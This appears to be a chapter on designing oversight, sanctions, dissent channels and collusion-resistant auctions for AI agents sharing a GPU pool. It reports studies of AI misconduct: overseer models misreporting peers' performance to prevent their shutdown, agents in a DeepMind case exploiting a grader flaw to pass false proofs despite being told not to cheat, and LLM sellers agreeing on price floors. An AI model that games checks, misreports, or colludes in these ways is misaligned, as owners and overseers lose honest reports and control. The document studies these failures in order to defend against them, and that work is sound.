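Tirole cites Michel Crozier's 1963 studies of a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly, where foremen usually sided with their workers, as evidence that supervisors protect the people they supervise. He expects most hidden rewards to take forms other than money. An AI overseer in the GPU pool might accept computing time or a favourable vote. It may also protect other models without a bribe. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that AI models assigned to assess other models may misreport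 those models' performance when an honest report would lead to a shutdown. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size.

Shared ownership creates a similar problem. If the same party owns both the overseer and the agent being audited, it can order the overseer to stay silent. The overseer should therefore be independent of the owners whose agents it audits, and preferably run on a different model from those agents. A second overseer can check some of the same jobs, with peer scoring to reward accurate reports, but this doesn't help if an agent can bribe both overseers.

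An agent can also pay an overseer in advance not to look. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this kind of bribe to Tirole's model and find that the principal can ignore the bribe if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Where audits are expensive, planted violations can help detect the bribe because an overseer that has agreed not to look will miss them.

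Raising the penalty for bribery can make corruption more likely. This happens in the equilibrium of a model by Spengler (2014), where an inspector watches a client and an official who may act corruptly together, and the higher penalty falls on the client. The inspector acts unpredictably in this equilibrium, as in the simpler inspection game, so the result is another reason to fix the audit rate in advance.

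### Approval, permissions or rewards

Even an overseer that nobody can bribe may want something different from what the owners want. Bergemann and colleagues ask how much power to give such an overseer. In their model, the overseer is weaker than the agent it watches and can't tell which action is best, but it can see the agent's bias, perhaps by reading the agent's written reasoning.

The earlier example of test repairs, which need between 0 and 100 hours a day, fits this model. With probability *p*, the agent now wants 30 hours more than necessary, and otherwise it wants the right amount. The overseer always wants 10 hours more than necessary. The owners' loss is again the square of the error.

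The owners could limit the overseer to approving or rejecting the agent. If it approves, the agent chooses the hours, and if it rejects, the repairs get a fixed 50 hours. The overseer's average loss is about 933 if it rejects, 400 if it approves a biased agent and 100 if it approves an unbiased one. It therefore always approves, and the owners lose 900*p* on average, the same as with no overseer.

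Alternatively, the overseer could set limits on the agent's choice. It would impose a cap of 90 hours on a biased agent, although the owners would prefer 70. It would also make an unbiased agent use at least 20 hours, even on days when the repairs need fewer. The owners lose about 633 with a biased agent and 27 with an unbiased one, or

*26.7 + 606.7p*

on average.

The overseer has the most power if it can design the agent's rewards, because it can then charge or pay the agent for each hour so that the agent chooses exactly what the overseer wants. As a result, the repairs always get 10 hours too many, and the owners lose 100 whatever the agent's bias.

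| Chance that the agent is biased | Loss with approval | Loss with limits | Loss with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 57 | 100 |
| 10% | 90 | 87 | 100 |
| 20% | 180 | 148 | 100 |

The owners do best with approval when *p* is below 1/11 (about 0.09), with limits when it is between 1/11 and 11/91 (about 0.12), and with rewards when it is higher. Giving the overseer more power lets it correct more of the agent's bias but also adds more of the overseer's own bias. Accepting an extra 10 hours every day is worthwhile only if the agent would otherwise take an extra 30 hours often enough.

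The overseer's bias matters just as much. If the agent has a 5% chance of being biased, the owners should let the overseer design rewards when its own bias is below about 6 hours, set limits when it is between about 6 and 8 hours, and only approve or reject when it is higher. The overseer always prefers more power, so its advice on how much it should have is of little use.

### A menu that removes the overseer's bias

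Bergemann and colleagues also found a way for the owners to use the overseer's knowledge without accepting its bias. The owners write a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the agent might have, and the overseer can only choose from it.

On a scale from 0 to 1, let *θ* be the best action, *a* the agent's action and *b* its bias. The schedule for an agent with bias *b̂* adds a reward of −2*b̂a* for ordinary actions. The agent's payoff is then

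*−(a − θ − b)² − 2b̂a = −(a − θ − (b − b̂))² + terms that don't depend on a*.

The agent behaves as if its bias were only *b* − *b̂*. If the overseer picks the schedule that matches the agent's true bias, the agent chooses *θ*.

Each schedule also allows two extreme actions, one far too high and one far too low, to discourage the overseer from choosing the wrong schedule. Without them, if the agent wants 30 hours too many, an overseer that wants 10 too many would pick the schedule meant for a bias of 20. The owners set the rewards for the extreme actions so that the agent takes one only when its remaining bias pushes its preferred choice below 0 or above 100 hours.

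Suppose the extremes are 160 hours and −60 hours. If the overseer picks the schedule for a bias of 20, the agent takes 10 hours too many, as the overseer wants, when the repairs need fewer than 90. On the other tenth of days, when they need 90 or more, the agent takes 160. The overseer's average loss is about 303, compared with 100 under the correct schedule, so it picks the correct one and the agent never uses the extremes.

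The owners don't need to know the overseer's bias, only a limit on its size, *w̄*. The upper extreme *ā* must satisfy

*ā > 1 + w̄ + √(w̄² + 2w̄)*.

For a limit of 10 hours, the upper extreme, *ā*, must be above about 156 hours, and the lower extreme, 1 − *ā*, must be below about −56. Neither is possible in a pool with 100 hours a day. The menu suits only decisions where the agent is able to go much too far in either direction and the owners would accept the result if it did.

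The overseer must also know the agent's bias exactly. If it mistook a bias of 30 hours for 25, the agent would take 160 hours on 5% of days. The owners' average loss would be about 219, more than twice what they would lose by letting a well-informed overseer design the rewards. The agent must respond precisely to the rewards, and the overseer must care only about the hours. If the agent could compensate the overseer for choosing a particular schedule, the bribery problem would return.

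### Graduated sanctions and appeals

If the owners harshly penalized every violation the overseer reported, they would remove many honest agents. If each agent runs one job a day, and the overseer audits 36% of jobs with a 10% false-alarm rate, an honest agent has about a 66% chance of being wrongly reported at least once in 30 days.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves. She found that long-lasting systems tended to let members settle disputes quickly and cheaply, and to use graduated sanctions, which start low and increase for serious or repeated breaches.

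In the GPU pool, the owners could suspend an agent after three reported violations in 30 days. An honest agent would have about a 9% chance of suspension each month, while one that broke the rule every day would have a chance above 99%. The penalties before suspension can be small, as long as later penalties make the total large enough to deter violations. If a first report costs an agent only 5 credits and has no later consequences, the agent will still break the rule to gain 10.

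A graduated scale also punishes a first offence lightly, so harsher penalties for repeat violations won't deter an agent that plans to delete the repository only once. The owners have to prevent such actions through permissions, or apply the heaviest penalty immediately.

Appeals reduce wrongful penalties more directly. Suppose a second reviewer checks every reported violation and is wrong 10% of the time, with errors independent of the overseer's. Wrongful penalties fall from 10% to 1% of audits of honest agents, and the detection rate falls from 80% to 72%. The overseer still has to audit about 35% of jobs, but an honest agent's expected loss per job falls from 1.43 credits to 0.14.

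A reviewer adds almost no benefit if it makes the same mistakes as the overseer, so the two should run on different models and rely on different evidence where possible. The overseer shouldn't hear appeals against its own reports. If appeals are expensive to review, the owners can require a small deposit and return it when an appeal succeeds.

### Who pays for punishment

If members police each other, the one that collects evidence or imposes a penalty bears the burden, while everyone benefits. Economists call this a second-order dilemma, because the members who are supposed to prevent free-riding can themselves free-ride on others' enforcement.

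Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested how language models handle this dilemma in a simulation called SanctSim. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The simulation multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. If all seven are in one group, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so each agent earns most by giving nothing.

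Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group that allows sanctions and one that does not. Members of the first group can spend up to 20 more tokens on sanctions, and they keep what they don't spend. Each token spent either gives another member one token or takes away three. Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes fully and nobody punishes, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.

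The simulation follows a 2006 experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach ran with human participants. In the table, free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | Not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
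| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the opposite. The models trained to reason at length (the o1 and o3 series) all contributed less than the others. Agents whose cooperation declined were more likely to explain their choices by appealing to game theory or the advantages of free-riding.

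The connection between reasoning and free-riding is less consistent than the paper's title suggests. At medium effort, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions and had no free riders, although it contributed only moderate amounts. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini only once each, and all the models date from early 2025 or before. The agents also chose their own groups, so we can't tell from the results how much the sanctions themselves increased cooperation.

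Punishment could also lose more tokens than it gained. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four tokens in total. GPT-4o never punished and earned 48.1 tokens a round, the most of any model. Llama contributed much more but earned only 46.8. Without punishments, its contributions would have brought in about 51. High-effort o3-mini earned 37, less than it would have if nobody had contributed or punished.

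SanctSim doesn't test graduated sanctions, because the agents' identifiers changed every round and nobody could recognise a repeat offender. But its results are a good reason not to rely on agents volunteering to punish each other. In the GPU pool, auditing 36% of the nine daily jobs at 4 credits each would cost about 13 credits a day, or 2.6 per owner, which the owners can pay as a fixed fee. If fines funded the audits instead, the overseer would run short of money whenever everyone complied, and would have a reason to report violations that never happened.

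## Keep disagreement visible and able to stop a decision

An overseer can catch members that break the rules, but the nine agents can also make a bad decision without breaking any. Suppose they are about to merge a new scheduler that has passed every shared test. E's agent ran it overnight on a large batch of jobs and saw it lose jobs whenever the queue held more than 500. No other agent knows this. If E's agent doesn't mention it, or mentions it and loses the vote, the group will merge the faulty scheduler even though one member had evidence of the fault.

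### Hidden profiles

Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. The facts known to everyone favour a wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when members share what each of them alone knows.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had four of each. When every student read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In 38 other groups, every student read all of A's bad points, but the good points were divided among the students, two each. These groups had all the facts between them, but only 18% chose A.

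Discussion tended to reinforce the error. In groups whose information favoured candidate B, 61% of students supported B before the discussion and 75% did afterwards, even though the researchers had warned them that others might have different information.

One reason is that widely known facts have more chances to come up. If each member mentions a fact it knows with probability *p*, a fact known to *n* members comes up with probability

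*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

With *p* = 0.3, a fact known to all nine agents comes up about 96% of the time, but one known only to E's agent comes up 30% of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Seven of the groups with divided information did choose A, and each had at least two members who favoured A from the start.

### Hidden profiles among AI agents

Language models have the same weakness. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options in scenarios such as hiring and property buying, and ran 400 episodes for each model. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the right option in about 85% of episodes, compared with only 17% to 36% for the other models. Four agents voting at random would reach a correct majority about 31% of the time, not counting ties.

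A group can fail because an agent doesn't realise that its own fact is decisive, or because the others hear the fact and still keep to the consensus. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tried to separate these causes. Across 15 models and 65 tasks, groups with divided information were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the information. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers made every agent disclose everything it knew in the first round. Accuracy rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Those agents could use the facts once they had them, so the main problem was getting the facts into the discussion.

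Longer discussions didn't solve the problem. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 23% of the time after 15 rounds and 13% after 20. Larger groups also did worse. Accuracy fell from 51% with three agents to 2% with seven, although the seven-agent groups worked on only five tasks. These models are from 2025, and Mythos 5's result suggests that newer ones can do much better. But most of the models Anthropic tested in 2026 still failed, so the designer shouldn't rely on open discussion.

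### Collecting evidence before opinions

Full disclosure may be impractical when each agent knows thousands of facts and can't tell which ones matter, so Li and colleagues also tested a shorter procedure. In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. The table shows how often groups were right on the same 18 tasks.

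| Model | Ordinary discussion | Short procedure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17% | 73% | 98% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 4% | 74% | Not tested |

The agents in these tests had no reason to hide anything. In the GPU pool, one of A's agents might keep quiet about a fault in A's scheduler, even if asked to share facts. The designer can reduce the problem by having the system automatically attach every agent's test logs to a proposed change.

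Each agent should also submit a sealed verdict, with its reasons, before it sees anyone else's. Otherwise, E's agent might see eight approvals and decide that the lost jobs were its own mistake. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) shows how much early disagreement can help. In its experiment, groups of three chose among four job candidates. When all three members began by preferring the same wrong candidate, 7% of groups chose the right one. The share rose to 26% when members disagreed but none was right, and to 62% when they disagreed and one was right.

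Disagreement seems to help by making people discuss the evidence more thoroughly. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, versus 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available information, versus 54%. An earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus found no similar benefit, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argue that its method of creating disagreement worked poorly. Sealed verdicts record disagreement before members start to conform, but they don't create it.

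A program can also decide who speaks next. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, designed a controller that asks every agent for its probabilities after each message. To challenge the leading answer or ask for an explanation, it calls on the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's average. To get new evidence, it calls on the agent that has spoken least. Suppose eight agents each think the scheduler is 90% likely to be sound, and E's agent puts it at 20%. The average is still about 82%, which looks like agreement, but the controller would identify E's agent as the furthest from the average and could ask it to explain.

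In tests on 12 models, the controller improved accuracy over fixed and unstructured discussions. Babu and colleagues give a statistical guarantee for the controller's choices, but it applies to a score that combines factors such as uncertainty, repetition and new evidence, so a choice can score well and still lead to the wrong answer. The controller also relies on agents to report their beliefs honestly, so an agent that wanted to waste time could claim extreme beliefs to get more turns.

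### Assigned and sincere dissent

If nobody disagrees, the designer could assign one agent to argue against the majority as a devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews which found that this improves group decisions. However, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared this role with sincere dissent and found that a sincere minority prompted people to produce more and better solutions.

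A sincere dissenter seems to have more effect than a devil's advocate even when both make the same arguments. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people who favoured a low compensation award discussed the amount with other group members, whose messages the researchers had written in advance. In some groups, one of those members argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for it. The arguments were identical, but devil's advocates mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that a role-player has less effect because nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending.

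Telling one AI agent to dissent can help a group or seriously harm it. When Li and colleagues did this in groups of four, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell from 89% to 31%. The test used only three tasks, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Designers should try assigned dissent on their own agents before making it a rule.

It is safer to give agents real reasons to disagree. The designer could have reviewers run different tests and use different models, then collect their initial verdicts before they talk. Each reviewer would then have different information, as in a hidden profile, so they must share their evidence before they vote.

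### The DeepMind cheating case

Agents can also object openly and still change nothing. In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a case study of 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, all the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could post on a public board, send private messages, and read a library that automatically stored every accepted proof. They were told not to cheat and that cheaters would get no credit.

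In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems correctly. Then one agent found a flaw in the grading software that let it pass off unproved claims as proofs. Its false proofs went into the library, and other agents found and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the software had marked the other 34 problems as solved.

DeepMind classed 9% of the agents as exploiters, which ignored the rule against cheating, and 5% as converts, which hesitated before joining in. Another 24% were whistleblowers, which refused to cheat and objected. The remaining 62% never noticed and kept working on honest proofs until no problems were left.

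The contest's rules encouraged honest agents to start cheating. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, each problem went permanently to the first agent whose proof passed, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a problem and then lose it to a false proof. One agent saw that cheaters went unpunished and concluded that the threat in its instructions was a bluff.

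One whistleblower audited the library, warned three other agents privately, filed formal reports, and stopped working in protest. Another confirmed the flaw in a test file, declined to exploit it, and warned everyone on the public board. A third demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, suggested ways to repair the grader.

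The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheaters 24 to 14, but their objections had no effect. They sent complaints through a feedback channel that they believed reached the organisers, but nobody read it until the run was over. They also had no power to challenge a proof, remove it from the library or penalise a cheater. Even a person who checked the complaints hourly would probably have been too late. To save the remaining problems, the system would have needed to pause grading automatically when agents objected.

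The Indian Express reports that DeepMind recommends communication channels that people can monitor, graduated sanctions, and rules that let agents take part in collective decisions. The researchers also argue that agents cut off from legitimate channels will build hidden ones. These proposals are reasonable, but the case doesn't show that they work, because DeepMind didn't compare this run with one in which someone read the complaints or in which whistleblowers could freeze the library.

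The percentages also don't predict how many agents would object elsewhere. All 100 ran on the same model and influenced each other, so they weren't 100 independent trials. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it's less likely to have been a fluke, but doesn't report whether the proportions were similar. At least one whistleblower guessed that the organisers were testing its honesty, and it might have behaved differently otherwise. The fraud was also easy to verify from the proofs, and agents might object less often to a bad decision when the evidence is ambiguous.

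### Minority reports and protected channels

In the GPU pool, an objection should be recorded as a minority report that stays attached to the decision. In a useful report, the agent states what it observed, how others can reproduce it, and what harm it expects. E's agent would describe the batch of jobs, provide its logs, and predict that the new scheduler will lose jobs when the queue exceeds 500.

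The rules must then give the report an effect. They could require someone in the majority to answer it in writing or run the test it describes before the merge. If the group still merges the change, the system could watch for the predicted failure and restore the old scheduler the first time a job disappears. This lets E's agent limit the harm even if it loses the vote. Watching for the failure also gives the designer a record of which agents' warnings prove correct.

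The channel that carries these reports should run outside the members' control, like the program that revokes authority. It should send each report to a named person and confirm receipt. If nobody responds by a deadline, the merge should stay on hold, because otherwise the majority could win by having the report ignored.

Members may also retaliate, for example by voting against everything E's agent proposes. Hiding the objector's name helps only if several agents could have written the report, because decisive evidence that only one agent holds identifies that agent. The rules therefore also need to protect the objector's hours, votes and access during the review. They should still penalize fabricating evidence, but not honest mistakes.

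### How many objections should trigger a review

The designer also has to decide how many objections should pause a merge and send it to an outside reviewer. Suppose that when a change is bad, one of the nine agents holds the decisive evidence and objects with probability 0.8. Each of the other eight objects by mistake with probability 0.05. When a change is good, all nine object by mistake with that probability. If the agents decide independently, a rule that escalates on one objection catches a bad change with probability

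*1 − 0.2 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.87*

and escalates a good change with probability

*1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37*.

A rule that requires two objections cuts false alarms to 7% but catches only about 28% of bad changes. Only one agent has the evidence, so its objection has no effect unless another agent objects by mistake. A threshold of two or more therefore suits problems that several members can see for themselves, but not hidden profiles.

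The better threshold depends on how much work a review takes and how much harm a bad merge does. Suppose five in every 100 changes are bad. Escalating on one objection leads to about 39 reviews and stops 4.3 of the five on average, while requiring two leads to about 8 reviews and stops 1.4. The lower threshold therefore takes about 11 extra reviews for each extra bad change it stops. That is worthwhile if a bad merge would do enough harm to justify 11 reviews, as it probably would if it affected the scheduler or the vote-counting code. For a change to the documentation, requiring two objections may be enough.

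Checking the evidence for an objection can work better than counting objectors. Suppose an agent running on a different model tries to reproduce every objection, and forwards 90% of the valid ones and 10% of the mistaken ones.

| Rule for escalating | Bad changes caught | Good changes escalated |
|---|---|---|
| One objection | 87% | 37% |
| Two objections | 28% | 7% |
| Three objections | 5% | 0.8% |
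| One objection that passes the check | 73% | 4% |

The check catches far more bad changes than the two-objection rule and raises fewer false alarms. It requires about 49 quick tests for every 100 changes, so it makes sense only if a test takes much less work than a full review. It also works only for claims that another agent can test, such as a claim that jobs are lost. An objection that the code will be hard to maintain would have to go directly to the reviewer.

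Anthropic notes that courts discount testimony from interested witnesses but protect a lone witness. The check does something similar for the nine agents. They can act on what E's agent found without having to trust that agent, and they don't have to become more trusting or more sceptical in general.

These figures also show the value of protecting objectors. If fear of retaliation reduced the informed agent's chance of objecting from 0.8 to 0.5, the one-objection rule would catch 67% of bad changes instead of 87%. Assigned dissenters shouldn't count towards any threshold, because they object to everything. If the designer counted one assigned dissenter, a two-objection rule would need only one other objection, so it would raise false alarms on about 34% of good changes.

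The agents on the shared model may also make the same mistake together. Five identical objections from them should count as one.

### Vetoes and obstruction

A veto is stronger than escalation because it lets a member stop a decision outright. It would let E's agent block the faulty scheduler without persuading anyone, but it would also let any hostile agent block every change. Even nine honest agents with vetoes would, at the error rate in the example, mistakenly block 37% of good changes between them.

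Agents can also use vetoes to extract payment. If only B's agent can lift its veto, it can demand GPU-hours for approving a change it knows is sound. An outside reviewer removes this opportunity, provided the review continues even if the objector withdraws. Otherwise, A could bribe E's agent to withdraw a valid objection.

For most decisions, a temporary veto is enough. An objection could pause a merge for one day, after which the change goes ahead unless the reviewer upholds the objection. If the reviewer never looks at the objection, the merge should stay on hold and the system should contact a second reviewer. Otherwise, the change would go ahead by default, as the false proofs did in DeepMind's experiment.

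The designer can limit obstruction by allowing each agent three unfounded objections a week. If each agent reviews 20 changes a week, an honest agent that wrongly objects to 5% of them would exceed the limit in fewer than 2% of weeks, while a hostile agent could delay only three changes a week. Owner A's three agents could still delay nine between them. A limit of three for each owner would prevent that, but A would exceed it in about 35% of weeks even if all its agents were honest. An equal limit for each owner therefore restricts honest agents more when their owner has several of them.

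Any limit can also be exploited. A could propose several doubtful but harmless changes on Monday, wait for E's agent to use up its objections, and propose a harmful one on Tuesday. An agent that has reached its limit should therefore still be able to pause a merge by providing evidence that another agent can reproduce. Its other objections should stay on the record without delaying the merge.

Vetoes favour whatever is already in place, which is dangerous when the existing code is causing harm. If the current scheduler starts deleting jobs, one owner shouldn't be able to keep it running by vetoing its removal. Vetoes therefore shouldn't apply to the emergency procedure for reversing changes.

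## Stop members from colluding or posing as several

Sealed bids and independent reviews protect a system only if its members act separately. Members collude when they coordinate for joint gain against the system's purpose. A single actor can do much the same by running several identities, called Sybil identities, to get more than one member's share or vote. Both methods can defeat rules that a member lying alone under one identity could not.

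### Two losing bidders who win for free

Members can exploit Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, which charge each winner for the loss it causes the others, by colluding or posing as several. Suppose two blocks of GPU time are for sale. One of A's agents needs both for a single job worth 10 credits. One of B's agents and one of C's each want one block and value it at 2. If all three bid honestly, A's agent wins and pays 4, the total value the other two lose.

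Now suppose B's and C's agents each bid 10. Together they outbid A's agent by 20 to 10, so each gets a block. The other agents' winning bids total 10 credits with or without B's agent, so B's agent pays nothing. C's agent pays nothing for the same reason. The blocks go to agents that value them at 4 in total instead of to A's agent, which values them at 10, and the designer collects no credits.

B's agent could not do this alone. If it bids 10 and C's agent bids 2, both still win, but B's agent pays 10 − 2 = 8 for a block worth 2 to it. Each agent therefore has to trust the other to bid high. This is fairly safe, because C's agent gets its block for free whether it bids 2 or 10, so it gains nothing by breaking the deal.

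Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* describes the same trick with two radio spectrum licences. One bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair, and two others each value a single licence at $0.5 billion. If those two each bid $2 billion, they get both licences for nothing. They would also pay nothing if they bid honestly and each really valued a licence at $2 billion, although the seller would have collected $2 billion if one of them had stayed away. Ausubel and Milgrom think this loss of revenue is enough to rule out VCG for most practical uses.

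The problems disappear if every bidder treats the blocks as substitutes, so that a higher price for one never reduces its demand for the other. If A's agent could use each block separately and valued each at 5 credits, B's and C's agents would each have to pay 5 to win a block worth 2 to them. But a single bidder that needs the blocks together can bring the problems back, depending on the other bidders' values. Large AI jobs often need all their processors at once, so the GPU pool is vulnerable to them.

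### One bidder under two names

If B controls both small bidders, it doesn't have to trust anyone. It can register a second agent, bid 10 under each name and take both blocks for free. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) treats such bids as a restricted kind of collusion that is easier to carry out, since a new email address costs almost nothing.

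A second name can also help a bidder that would have won anyway. In one of their examples, a bidder values each of two goods at 7, and a rival values the pair at 12. Under one name, the bidder wins both and pays 12. Under two names that each bid the true value of 7 for one good, it pays 5 for each, or 10 in total.

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for combinations of goods can always be efficient while giving bidders no reason to lie or bid under extra names. They assumed such an auction existed and derived a contradiction from three cases.

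1. One agent values the first block at 7, another values the second at 7, and a third wants only the pair, at 9. The first two must win. Each would still have won with a bid just above 2, and the auction can't charge an agent more than it bids. So each must pay about 2 at most, or it would gain by bidding lower.
2. One agent values each block at 7, and its only rival values the pair at 9. By splitting into two names, it could recreate the first case and pay about 4 in total. The auction therefore can't charge it more than that under its own name.
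3. One agent values each block at 4, and its rival again values the pair at 9. The agent should lose, because 8 is less than 9. But if it claims to value each block at 7, it gets both for about 4. It gains by lying, so the auction can't exist.

VCG is safe from false names if the blocks are identical and each extra one is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. The designer could also sell all the blocks as one bundle, because extra names would then only add rival bids. But B's and C's agents could then never share the blocks, even when sharing was the best use of them. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) proposes a protocol that resists false names and did better in simulations than selling one bundle, but it does not guarantee an efficient result.

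### Group strategyproofness and its price

A mechanism is group strategyproof if no group can coordinate its reports so that at least one of its members gains and none loses. Let *t* be the group's true reports, *r* any other reports it could make, and *s* whatever everyone else reports. There must be no group and no *r* for which

*uᵢ(r, s) ≥ uᵢ(t, s)*

for every member *i* of the group, with a strict gain for at least one of them. A weaker version rules out only lies from which every member of the group gains.

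An auction that prevents collusion usually has to give up some efficiency. Ausubel and Milgrom cite 1979 theorems by Green and Laffont and by Holmström showing that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only strategyproof mechanism that always gives goods to those who value them most and involves no payments by or to losing bidders. Since two bidders can gain by colluding under VCG, a group-strategyproof auction has to either sometimes allocate goods inefficiently or involve payments by or to losing bidders.

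A fixed price is one alternative. At 4 credits a block, A's agent buys both and the other two buy nothing. If there are enough blocks for everyone willing to pay, no group can lower the price by misreporting. But at 6 credits a block nobody buys, and both blocks go unused, even though together they are worth 10 to A's agent. The designer has to set the price without knowing what the blocks are worth to the agents.

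A mechanism that prevents collusion doesn't necessarily prevent members from using false names, or the reverse. Dominant resource fairness withstands groups that coordinate their reports. But if five members share 100 hours equally and one of them registers twice, that member gets two of six shares, or about 33 hours instead of 20. In a second-price auction for one block, extra names can't help a bidder, but a rival can agree to stay out.

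The payment rule also affects how easily such a pact holds. Marshall and Marx (2006) showed in *Bidder collusion* that a cartel that cannot control its members' bids can eliminate competition among them in a second-price auction but not in a first-price one. Suppose D's agent values a block at 9, B's agent at 7 and an outsider at 4. In a second-price auction, D's agent still bids 9, so B's agent would have to pay 9 to break the pact. In a first-price auction, D's agent gains from the pact only if it bids low, perhaps 4.10, and B's agent can then win with 4.20.

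The designer could switch to first-price rules for this reason, but would lose strategyproofness. The switch also wouldn't help against owner A, which controls the bids of all three of its agents.

### When collusion lasts

Most pacts need some way to punish members that break them. Suppose *n* agents sell spare GPU-hours every day and agree on a high price that earns them *Π* in total. An agent that undercuts the others slightly takes nearly all of *Π* for one day, and then a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If *δ* is the probability that the same sellers will meet again the next day, an agent does best to keep the pact when

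*Π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π*, or *δ ≥ 1 − 1/n*.

To sustain a pact, three sellers need at least a 67% chance of meeting again, and eight need 87.5%. Small groups that meet often can therefore collude more easily. Visible prices also help them, because they notice cheating sooner. If the others take *k* days to notice, the condition becomes *δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n*, so three sellers that check prices once a week need a daily *δ* of about 94%.

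Agents running on the same model may be able to collude without negotiating, because each can predict what the others will do. That ability can also break a pact, as when all of Anthropic's agents defected at once in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Anthropic also tested agents in a pricing game. Three to eight sellers paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In standard theory, a single round of competition drives the price down to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

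Although the agents had no direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but sellers with equal costs would also match prices under perfect competition. Anthropic does not report the number of runs or, more importantly, how far prices stayed above 10. The explicit price floors are much clearer evidence of collusion.

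### Enforced rules and written prohibitions

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with rules that a program enforces. Two firms run by language models each made two products in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The firms could not send each other messages.

The study builds on an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which one firm could make the first of two products for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and its rival had the reverse costs. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total output. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 a round. If they divide the market, so that each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, prices rise from about 63 to 70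 and each firm earns 1,800, about 356 more a round. Lin and colleagues found that the firms divided the market in all ten runs with these costs.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market under three conditions: without rules, with a written ban on collusion in each firm's prompt, and with a public governance graph. The graph is a fixed file that lists the possible statuses for each firm (such as active, warned, fined and suspended), the evidence that changes a firm's status, and how a firm can return to good standing. One program looks for signs of collusion in the firms' output, and another applies the sanctions and logs them. Neither program uses a language model. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%.

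As with audits, enforcement deters collusion if the chance of a sanction times its cost is at least the gain from colluding. With the figures from the original experiment, a 35% fine is 630, so the program would have to catch at least 56% of collusive rounds. With a 100% fine, catching 20% would be enough.

The researchers rated collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the competitive level. They did 90 runs under each set of rules.

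| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
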